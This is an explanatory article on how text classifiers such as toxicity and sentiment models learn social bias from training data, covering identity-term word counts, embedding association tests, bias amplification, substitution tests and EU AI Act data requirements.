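# Social bias that text classifiers learn from human writing, and how curating and augmenting the training data reduces it

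## What text classifiers do and what it means for one to be biased

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a category, or a score for a category, to a piece of text. Classifiers filter spam and sort forum comments into toxic and harmless, or product reviews into positive and negative. Some employers use them to decide which job applications a recruiter reads first. Developers usually collect texts, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels, instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. The model learns patterns that connect the wording to the labels. Since people wrote the texts and chose the labels, some of those patterns are stereotypes. For example, changing "straight" to "gay" in a harmless sentence can be enough to make a classifier label it toxic. Many of the remedies researchers have tried change the training data, either by selecting different examples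 or by adding artificial ones.

### From labelled examples to a score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a toxicity classifier that a lot of later work takes as its starting point. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with online abuse, and trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, with toxic defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion.

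Training a model on such a set goes roughly like this. A program cuts each comment into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through a network with a great many adjustable parameters. Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, a type that scans short runs of neighbouring words for patterns. For a text x the network produces a single number g(x), the logit, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the logit into the range between 0 and 1:

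f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

This f(x) is the score. People read a score of 0.9 as "90% likely to be toxic", though nothing guarantees that nine in ten comments with that score are toxic.

The program next compares the score with the human label. A common measure of the error, or loss, is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A toxic comment with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the whole training set many times. The model comes to rely on any word that helps predict the raters' labels, whether or not that word is a good reason for a high score.

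Most classifiers today are built in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches a model general patterns of language from a very large corpus, usually by having it predict missing or following words. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set for one task, such as the labelled comments above. Stereotypes can enter at either stage. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that biases from the large corpus may survive fine-tuning and reach the finished application, despite any safeguards developers add in between.

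### Thresholds and errors

A score decides nothing until somebody picks a threshold, the score above which a text goes into the category. Take an invented forum with 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. (The share is realistic: 9.6% of the 31,866 comments that Dixon and colleagues held back for testing were toxic.) With some threshold, the results might be these:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
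|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 45 harmless comments that the classifier flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all harmless comments, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The 20 toxic comments that it missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all toxic comments, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged comments that are harmless, which is 45 out of 125, or 36%.

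Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues set theirs at the point where the two error rates are equal on ordinary comments. A higher threshold would probably suit a site that deletes comments without human review.

Researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to judge a classifier without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. The first version of the Wikipedia classifier had an average AUC of 0.960.

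By that standard it was a good model, yet it gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". A model can do both because few comments contain any one such word. In the Wikipedia data, "gay" appeared in about 0.5% of comments. If 10 of the invented forum's 900 harmless comments contain "gay" and the classifier flags 6 of them, the false positive rate for those 10 is 60%, against 4.4% for the other 890 (39 flags). The table above stays the same, and the overall false positive rate is still 5%.

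### Unintended bias

The best-known example comes from Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. A toxicity model gave the sentence "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Neither sentence is rude, and they differ in only one word. In logits, the quantity that the network computes, the first sentence is at about +3.9 and the second at about −3.9. In the same year, Ji Ho Park, Jamin Shin and Pascale Fung described an abusive-language detector that labelled "You are a good woman" sexist.

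Such models react this way because the words appear so often in abusive training examples that the models learn to treat them as signs of abuse. The simplest way to detect this bias is a substitution test, which compares scores on texts that differ only in an identity term or name.

A classifier has unintended bias when its scores or errors differ between groups in a way its task does not call for. Dixon and colleagues note that a toxicity model is meant to be biased toward giving toxic comments higher scores, and would be useless otherwise, but its scores are not meant to depend on the gender of the people in the comment. Some differences between groups may be justified by the task. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so, as Garg and colleagues concede, a model may be right to score the first one higher.

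Dixon and colleagues use a narrower definition. Earlier research on fairness had suggested that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. But a site that filters comments seldom knows its writers' religion or sexuality, so Dixon and colleagues asked instead whether the model performs better for comments about some groups than for comments about others. As a first step, they considered only comments that contain particular identity terms, which are words that name a social group or mark a person as belonging to one, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "she". They drew up a list of 51 such terms by hand.

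Dixon and colleagues focus on a small set of terms, so anyone with a word list can measure bias as they define it. But a model could pass this test and still penalise the way a group writes, or mishandle comments that discuss a group without naming it. They call their focus on these terms "only a first step", which seems fair.

### The same scores in different uses

They also distinguish unintended bias, a property of the model, from unfairness, their term for the harm that may result from using it. To see why, suppose three websites use the same model, and it scores comments containing "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic.

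The first site deletes every comment that scores above the threshold. This harms people who want to discuss subjects where the word "gay" comes up naturally, because they now find it hard to do so there. On the second site, moderators read every comment before it appears, starting with those the software scores highest. Harmless comments containing "gay" therefore appear sooner, and the bias harms everyone else by delaying their comments. The third site also reviews every comment but publishes them in batches. Since all the comments in a batch appear at the same time, the bias may not harm any author.

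These are thought experiments, and Dixon and colleagues did not study real sites of the three kinds. The third case also shows only that the model is fair to writers. A moderator who sees 98% next to a harmless sentence might still be swayed by it.

The effect of a scoring error depends on how a site uses the scores. If software deletes comments that score above 0.8, a harmless comment that scores 0.6 when it should score 0.1 still stays up. In a queue sorted by score, the same error moves that comment ahead of everything with a score in between. Error rates at one threshold can therefore miss a bias that matters a great deal to a site that sorts comments by score. Developers often cannot know who will use their model or how, so Dixon and colleagues chose to reduce the bias in the model itself, hoping to make many different uses fairer at once.

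### Where classifiers work in 2026

Moderation of online posts is the best documented use of text classifiers, and companies are automating more of it. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that the new tools run on large language models, the pretrained models behind chatbots. A language model that decides whether a post breaks a rule is also a text classifier, but a much larger one.

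According to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models at Meta have already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wants them to handle 90% of requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. People still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

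Meta reports that in early tests its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In internal tests cited by the Financial Times, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. But some employees told the newspaper that the rollout is too fast, that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that the company lacks adequate measures of how well they perform. Meta rejects all of these claims.

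The published figures are averages, which makes them a poor measure of bias. Meta writes that it tests its systems "to protect against bias", but the announcement gives no error rates for posts about particular groups, and the invented forum above shows how much a good average can hide. The models also learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so any leanings those reviewers had are in the training data.

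The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in 2026 that automated moderation has become "the new norm". It cites a 2025 joint declaration in which human-rights experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that biased datasets can amplify existing inequalities. It also cites GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, on systems that wrongly suppress legitimate LGBTQ content. This is the same error as in the "Some people are gay" example, but here content is actually deleted. EFF acknowledges that automation spares human moderators from seeing some horrific material.

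Text classifiers also have less noticed uses. Companies run sentiment analysis, which sorts text by whether it expresses a positive or negative attitude, on reviews and social media posts about their products. Employers use classifiers to screen job applications. Görge and colleagues describe how AI developers score texts for hate speech, toxicity or stereotypes and remove the offending ones before training a language model on the rest. A filter with the faults of the 2018 toxicity model would also remove harmless sentences about gay people, leaving fewer of them in the language model's training data.

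### What European law requires of the data

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act, as amended, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the system will be used, and it must be as complete and free of errors as possible. The same rules cover labelling and cleaning.

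This duty does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed it. *Article 113* of the Act now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those include AI in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, so a classifier that filters job applications is covered. Annex III does not list moderation of online comments, where most of the research on biased classifiers has been done. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028.

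The amendment also added Article 4a, which gives developers a legal basis for processing sensitive data to address bias, where this is strictly necessary, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. This could matter for a hiring tool, because developers can't compare its error rates across religions without knowing the applicants' religion.

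Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable. Görge and colleagues complain that the technical standards and codes of practice also lack concrete guidance for free text. A developer who finds a bias can deal with it in the data in two broad ways. Data curation means choosing, removing, weighting or relabelling existing training examples. Data augmentation means adding examples, often altered copies of existing ones, such as a harmless comment about straight people with "straight" changed to "gay" and the label kept the same.

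## How patterns in human writing become skewed predictions

To fix a biased classifier by changing its data, a developer has to know which data caused the bias. It may come from the labelled examples, but it may also come from the far larger body of unlabelled text from which most classifiers learn what words mean. In that case, the bias can remain even when the labels are well balanced.

### Word counts in the Wikipedia comments

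Word counts alone can make the classifier biased, even if the people who rated the Wikipedia comments were not prejudiced. Dixon and colleagues compared how often their identity terms occur in toxic comments and in comments overall, and published the figures for thirteen terms. The last column of this table, which is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper, shows how likely a comment containing the term is to be toxic.

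| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
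| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of finding a word in a toxic comment into the chance that a comment with that word is toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

P(toxic) is the share of all comments that are toxic. Dixon and colleagues report it only for their test set (9.6%), so the calculation assumes that the training comments have the same share. The result is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58% for "gay" and 0.0009 × 0.096 / 0.001 ≈ 9% for "atheist". A comment with "gay" is therefore six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment, and a comment with "atheist" is slightly less likely than average. The published percentages are rounded, so the true figure for "gay" could be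 between about 48% and 68%.

In whole comments, about 640 of the 127,820 training examples contain "gay". Roughly 370 of those are toxic and 270 are harmless.

### How a ratio becomes a weight

The easiest classifier to follow is a linear one, which gives every word a weight. To score a comment, it adds up the weights of the words in it, plus a constant b:

g(x) = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The sigmoid turns this logit into a score, as before. An old method called naive Bayes takes the weights straight from word counts. Its constant is the logarithm of the odds that any comment is toxic, ln(0.096 / 0.904) = −2.24. The weight of a word is the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in toxic comments than in harmless ones. (The full method also makes a small correction for words that are absent, which makes little difference here.)

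By subtraction, "gay" occurs in 0.23% of harmless comments. It is therefore about 12.8 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and its weight is ln(12.8) = 2.55. "Atheist" is 0.89 times as common in toxic comments, so its weight is −0.12. If the other words in "I am a gay man" have zero weight, the logit is −2.24 + 2.55 = 0.31, and the score is 0.58. Under the same assumption, "I am an atheist" scores 0.09. These scores match the Bayes figures. The 0.58 is the share of Wikipedia comments containing "gay" that are toxic, but it is far too high for "I am a gay man", which is harmless.

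Logistic regression, a more common linear method, adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss, which can weaken the effect. If most of the toxic comments with "gay" also contain a swear word, the swear word gets part of the weight that "gay" would otherwise have. But "gay" keeps some of it unless the other words account for all of the extra toxicity.

### Why training and testing leave the error in place

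Training does not correct this bad score, because 0.58 gives the lowest loss for a model that can see only whether the word is present. A lower score would reduce the loss on the 270 harmless comments but increase it by more on the 370 toxic ones.

The neural network that Dixon and colleagues trained does not have this limit. It reads short runs of words, so it could in principle learn that "I am a gay man" and an insult containing "gay" are different things. They explain that it didn't because, with too few examples, the model gets "no error signal" that would require the distinction. The 270 harmless comments make up about 0.2% of the training set, and presumably few of them look much like "I am a gay man". Linking one word to a label is simpler than learning the distinction, and Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for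 Text Classification* that models often learn the simplest associations that can predict the labels.

Comment length makes this bias worse. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be shorter than harmless ones, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to length. A short, harmless sentence containing "gay" therefore has two features that the classifier associates with abuse.

Wrong labels can produce the same skew, as can the way developers pick comments for labelling, and Borkan and colleagues list both as possible sources. But correct labels are no protection. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, describes what happened with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. The team tested the model, which did well, and audited the raters' labels. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. A second audit showed that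 most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. What the training set lacked was enough harmless comments with the same terms. (In the Wikipedia table only "gay" passes the halfway mark, so Perspective's data seem to have been more skewed.)

The test results are good because developers normally set aside part of the collected data for testing, so the test set has the same skew as the training set. A classifier that treats "gay" as a warning sign will therefore be right more often than wrong on the test set. As in the invented forum, its errors hardly change the overall rates, because only about 70 of the 31,866 comments in the Wikipedia test set should be harmless ones that contain "gay".

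Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, found the same problem with words for women in tweets. They concluded that the original test set could not measure this bias, because different terms occur in very different contexts and with different shares of misogynous tweets. So they wrote 1,464 artificial sentences in which every term appears in the same contexts. Their classifier's average AUC was 0.72 on the ordinary tweets and 0.63 on the artificial sentences. Some of that drop may be due to how odd the artificial sentences are, such as "appreciate" followed by a word for women.

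### Associations from unlabelled text

A classifier can also be biased about words that never appear in its labelled examples, because it usually starts from a representation of language that someone else built from unlabelled text.

The simplest such representation is a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program calculates the vectors from a huge corpus by looking at which words occur near each other, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. If a classifier's labelled data contain "superb" but not "magnificent", it can still treat the two alike because their vectors are close. It can also treat a person's name like other words with similar vectors, which can skew its predictions.

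*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; revised version in *Science*, 2017) measures such associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can, and researchers take faster sorting as a sign that two ideas are linked in a person's mind. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

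The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). For a single word w, the association is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The effect size d compares the two target sets, measured in standard deviations:

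d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

Suppose flowers have an average association of 0.15 and insects −0.05, and the standard deviation over all the words is 0.13 (these numbers are invented). Then d = 0.20 / 0.13, or about 1.5, where the highest possible value is 2. To get the p-value, a permutation test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one.

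Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a standard set of embeddings calculated from 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and European-American names as more pleasant than African-American names, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family (1.81), and words for women were closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06). The word lists came from published psychology experiments, so nobody could have picked them to suit the embeddings, although the researchers removed some rare names. The tests also gave significant results on word2vec embeddings trained on Google News.

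Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then compared the vectors of 50 occupations with American labour statistics. The more strongly an occupation's vector was associated with female words, the larger the share of women who work in it, with a correlation of 0.90. This result complicates filtering out prejudice automatically, because a true fact about who works as a nurse and an insulting association with a name are both distances between vectors. The researchers argue that only the harm it does distinguishes prejudice from other associations, so removing it takes knowledge of the society as well as an algorithm.

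The test's effect sizes are not comparable with those from experiments on people, because its "subjects" are words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed the result for European-American and African-American names but found no clear difference in positive or negative emotion between male and female names.

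### A sentiment classifier that scores names

An association between word vectors does no harm until an application uses it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described a crude sentiment classifier that adds up how positive each word's vector is, and pointed out that it would score film reviews partly by the actors' names. In 2017 Robyn Speer, who works on the ConceptNet knowledge graph, built a similar classifier for a tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*.

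Speer deliberately made the most ordinary choice at each step. The inputs were GloVe vectors, and the labelled data were a well-known list of positive and negative English words. Speer trained a logistic classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word was positive or negative, and it was right for 95% of held-out words. A sentence's score was the average logit of its words, with positive numbers for positive sentiment.

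"Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, while the same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican". "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Each name sentence's score is an average over its four words, so the gap of 2.7 means that the names themselves differ by almost 11 logits. In a 100-word review, the same change of name would move the average by only about 0.1.

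To see whether a few odd names explained this, Speer scored 153 names typical of four groups: white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.0, whereas it would be about 1 if there were no real difference between the groups.

To test whether the bias came from the vectors or the labelled list, Speer kept the list and changed the vectors. With word2vec the F-statistic rose to 15.6, so vectors trained on edited news were no less biased than those trained on the open web. With ConceptNet Numberbatch, embeddings that Speer's own project had adjusted to remove some ethnic and gender associations, it fell to 3.8, and accuracy on the held-back words rose to 97%. Adding 800 neutral words to the labelled data had made little difference. These results are good evidence that the bias came from the vectors,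 but weaker evidence that Numberbatch fixes it, because the project uses the same lists of names to check its releases for bias.

Deleting a word from the labelled examples doesn't remove the information about it in the embeddings. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. In one version, they deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his" before training. When they tested the neural network from this version on biographies that still contained "she", it gave the word much more weight than a network trained on biographies that included the word. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let a network respond to words that were missing from its labelled examples.

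Embeddings with one fixed vector per word are old technology, but the associations persist in newer models. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) tested popular newer models and found "nurse" and "homemaker" closer to female terms, and "CEO" and "boss" closer to male ones. For other professions the models disagreed, sometimes even on which gender the profession was closer to, and the result depended on the exact words in the test. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias found in one embedding model is present in another.

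### Whether models amplify a skew

A classifier can exaggerate a skew as well as copy it. In the earlier example, a comment in which "gay" is the only clue scores 0.58. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every such comment, although about 42% of the comments with the word are harmless.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the standard demonstration, with images. Their system looks at a photograph and names both the activity and the person doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, their bias score is the share of pictures of the activity that show that gender, where c counts the pictures:

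b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

In the training data, 66% of the people cooking were women, but in the system's predictions for new pictures, 84% were. For each of 212 activities, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that was more common in the training pictures and compared its share there with its share in the predictions. That share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender had at least 70% of the training pictures. However, it rose for only 46% of the activities.

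*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that Zhao's measure mixes up different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is in the data overall. For instance, Zhao's system predicts both gender and activity, but the measure doesn't separate errors in one from errors in the other. The paper also recommends confidence intervals, because fairness varies from one training run to the next. *DPA* (2024), which reviews such measures, adds that Zhao's fails on balanced data. The measure averages only over activities that lean towards one gender in training, so if every activity had equal numbers of men and women, there would be nothing to average.

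In the biographies, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of each word, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the smaller group's share must fall whenever the classifier recognises that group less often. Here, the ratio of women to men among the recognised surgeons is the original ratio multiplied by 54.5 / 71, or about 0.77. If a recruiter searched for surgeons with this classifier, and a second system learned from the recruiter's choices, the share of women would shrink again. Across the 28 occupations, the gap in recognition had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps, but the correlation was still 0.74.

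Language models can also amplify the skew in their training data. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the text that OLMo 7B produces about 220 occupations with Dolma, the public corpus it was trained on. The split between male and female words was on average 0.25 away from 50:50 in the corpus, equivalent to 75:25, and 0.35 away in the model's output, equivalent to 85:15. The two figures are not fully comparable, because for the output the researchers discarded every text that contained both male and female words, which may have made the rest look more one-sided. Further training on instructions and answers reduced the distance to 0.21, and a version also trained on human preferences over-represented women in most occupations. The study examined text generation, not classification, and unlike some later experiments, it did not alter the corpus to see what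 would change.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) reports a controlled experiment with images in which models amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model was supposed to predict. Amplification also varied with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account of how such design choices interact with imbalance between groups. If the result about recognition carries over to text, toxicity classifiers are prone to amplifying bias, because spotting the word "gay" is much easier than telling abuse from ordinary talk.

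### Inspecting a corpus by counting

A developer can look for many of these skews before training a classifier. With labelled data, the developer can list identity terms, count how many examples in each category contain each term, and compare the share of those examples that are toxic with the share in the whole set. This is the method behind the table of Wikipedia terms, and Dixon and colleagues also applied it separately to comments of different lengths.

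Toxicity rates for rare terms are less reliable. The table's percentages imply that about 38 comments contained "bisexual", of which roughly one was toxic. The resulting rate of 3% is below average, but a second toxic comment would have doubled it. Nozza and colleagues dropped terms that occurred fewer than three times in their tweets, which is a very low threshold.

Unlabelled text has no categories to compare, so the developer counts which words occur together. For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma, split them into sentences, and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. The share of female words is then

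female share = female words / (female words + male words)

Only 28 of the 220 occupations had a female share above one half. The highest was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

Whether such a number counts as a skew depends on what the developer compares it with. Compared with US labour statistics, Dolma mentions women too seldom in nearly every occupation, including healthcare support. But because women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, this under-representation brings the corpus close to an even split for healthcare support, with a distance of only 0.01. A developer who compared the corpus only with an even split would therefore miss the skew.

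Counting also misses anything that isn't on the list. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who doesn't think to test for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes an algorithm that searches embeddings for biased associations without a hand-made list, and most of the associations it found matched human stereotypes in a crowdsourcing study. A simple count also ignores meaning, so it treats "black" in "black coffee" as an identity term and doesn't distinguish an attack on gay people from a complaint about such an attack. And it doesn't show whether a toxic label is correct, which matters when raters misjudge the way a group writes.

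Finally, a classifier can infer a person's group from words that no sensible list of identity terms would include. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, a classifier could still guess the person's gender correctly 68% of the time, in a sample where chance would give 50%. Some clues were obvious, such as "husband" and "mother", but so many words correlated at least slightly with gender that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all.

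## Testing a classifier by swapping identity words

Word counts show which biases a classifier may have picked up from its data. A substitution test shows how the finished classifier behaves. The test requires no access to the training data or the model's internals, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product.

### How to run a substitution test

1. Choose the groups to compare and the words that will stand for them. Words that fit the same slot in a sentence work best, such as "my sister" and "my brother".
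2. Write or collect sentences. Many testers write templates, which are sentences with a blank for the person, because a few templates and a word list yield thousands of test sentences. Others take real comments that already contain an identity term.
3. Swap the words and repair the grammar. "Her" becomes "him" in one sentence and "his" in another, and a sentence about a man and "his followers" needs two changes.
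4. Run every version through the classifier and subtract the scores, always in the same order, so that the sign shows which group scored higher.
5. Check whether the differences consistently point in one direction. A common tool for this is the paired t-test:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

The further t is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. If 1,584 pairs have a mean difference of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented numbers), t is about 4.0, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. With only 44 pairs, the same mean and standard deviation give a t of about 0.7, which chance could easily produce. So with enough sentences, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, and the tester has to look at its size separately.

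### A test of 219 sentiment systems

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) applied this procedure to the entries in a public competition. Fifty teams had built systems that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet expresses anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive it is overall (its valence).

The test sentences, known as the Equity Evaluation Corpus, come from eleven templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", and four are neutral, as in "I saw [person] in the market". The [person] slot takes 60 words or phrases: ten male and ten female phrases, such as "my uncle" and "my aunt", and 40 first names, half typical of African Americans and half of European Americans. Each of the seven emotional templates takes 20 emotion words, which gives 7 × 60 × 20 + 4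 × 60 = 8,640 sentences. The teams had to run their systems on these sentences without knowing their purpose, so they could not tune the systems to pass the test.

To test for gender bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores for the ten pairs of phrases in each sentence, and the average score for female names with the average for male names, which gave 1,584 comparisons per system. For race they compared only averages, 20 names against 20, which gave 144. They ran 438 t-tests, one for gender and one for race on each system. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 22 of these would look significant by chance even if every system were unbiased. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0001.

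The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to each group.

| Task | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African-American names | Higher for European-American names | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
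| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

In total, 76% of the systems consistently scored one gender higher, and 85% consistently scored one race higher. Most systems gave sentences with African-American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for joy, which closely fits a stereotype. The gender results are more mixed. More systems scored sentences about women higher for joy and anger, but more scored sentences about men higher for fear.

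Most of the differences were small. Among the systems with a significant bias, the average difference was about 0.03 or less, but changing one word or phrase produced a difference as large as 0.34 for a single pair. Race differences were smaller than gender differences, probably in part because averaging over 20 names reduces extreme differences.

A system without a significant gender difference could still be unfair. On the anger task, the scores of the twelve such systems changed by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as those of the biased systems. The t-test missed these changes because it detects only a consistent difference in one direction, and the scores rose about as often as they fell. Most of the systems that passed the test also did poorly on real tweets.

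Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish where the biases came from. Their own simple baseline learned only from the words in the labelled tweets, with no embeddings or other outside resources. It showed small gender differences and almost no race differences, with less than 0.002 between its most extreme race comparisons. This suggests that the other systems got much of their race bias from embeddings and word lists.

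### When a small shift changes the verdict

If a site deletes comments that score above a threshold, the same shift in score can change whether one comment is deleted but not another. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and replacing "he" with "she" adds 0.03 to every score. The filter now deletes a comment that went from 0.48 to 0.51, but keeps one that went from 0.20 to 0.23. If 2% of comments score between 0.47 and 0.50 before the swap, the shift changes the outcome for about 2% of comments.

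Swapping an identity word can also change a classifier's score substantially without changing its verdict. The toxicity model that Garg and colleagues tested gave "Some people are Muslim" a score of 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, both sentences pass, so a tester who counted only changed verdicts would miss this difference, which matters on a site that sorts comments by score.

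The choice of sentences also affects the size of the shift. If a swap adds 0.12 to the logit, a score of 0.48 rises to 0.51, but a score of 0.02 rises only to about 0.022, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at the ends. Sentences the classifier is already certain about can therefore hide a bias. It makes sense to include some borderline sentences and to report both shifts and flips.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

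Garg and colleagues proposed a single number for how much a classifier's scores depend on identity terms, the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a sentence x, let Φ(x) be the set of all versions of x with the identity term exchanged for another on the list. The gap is the average absolute difference between the score of x and the scores of those versions:

gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

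They published their model's scores for five versions of one sentence. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98, and the versions with "Muslim", "Jewish", "Christian" and "straight" scored 0.46, 0.28, 0.04 and 0.02. The gap for the first sentence, using just these four swaps, is

(0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78

The same calculation for "Some people are straight" gives 0.42, even though that sentence's score of 0.02 is sensible. The gap shows that the scores differ but not which of them is wrong, and taking absolute values removes the direction of the bias.

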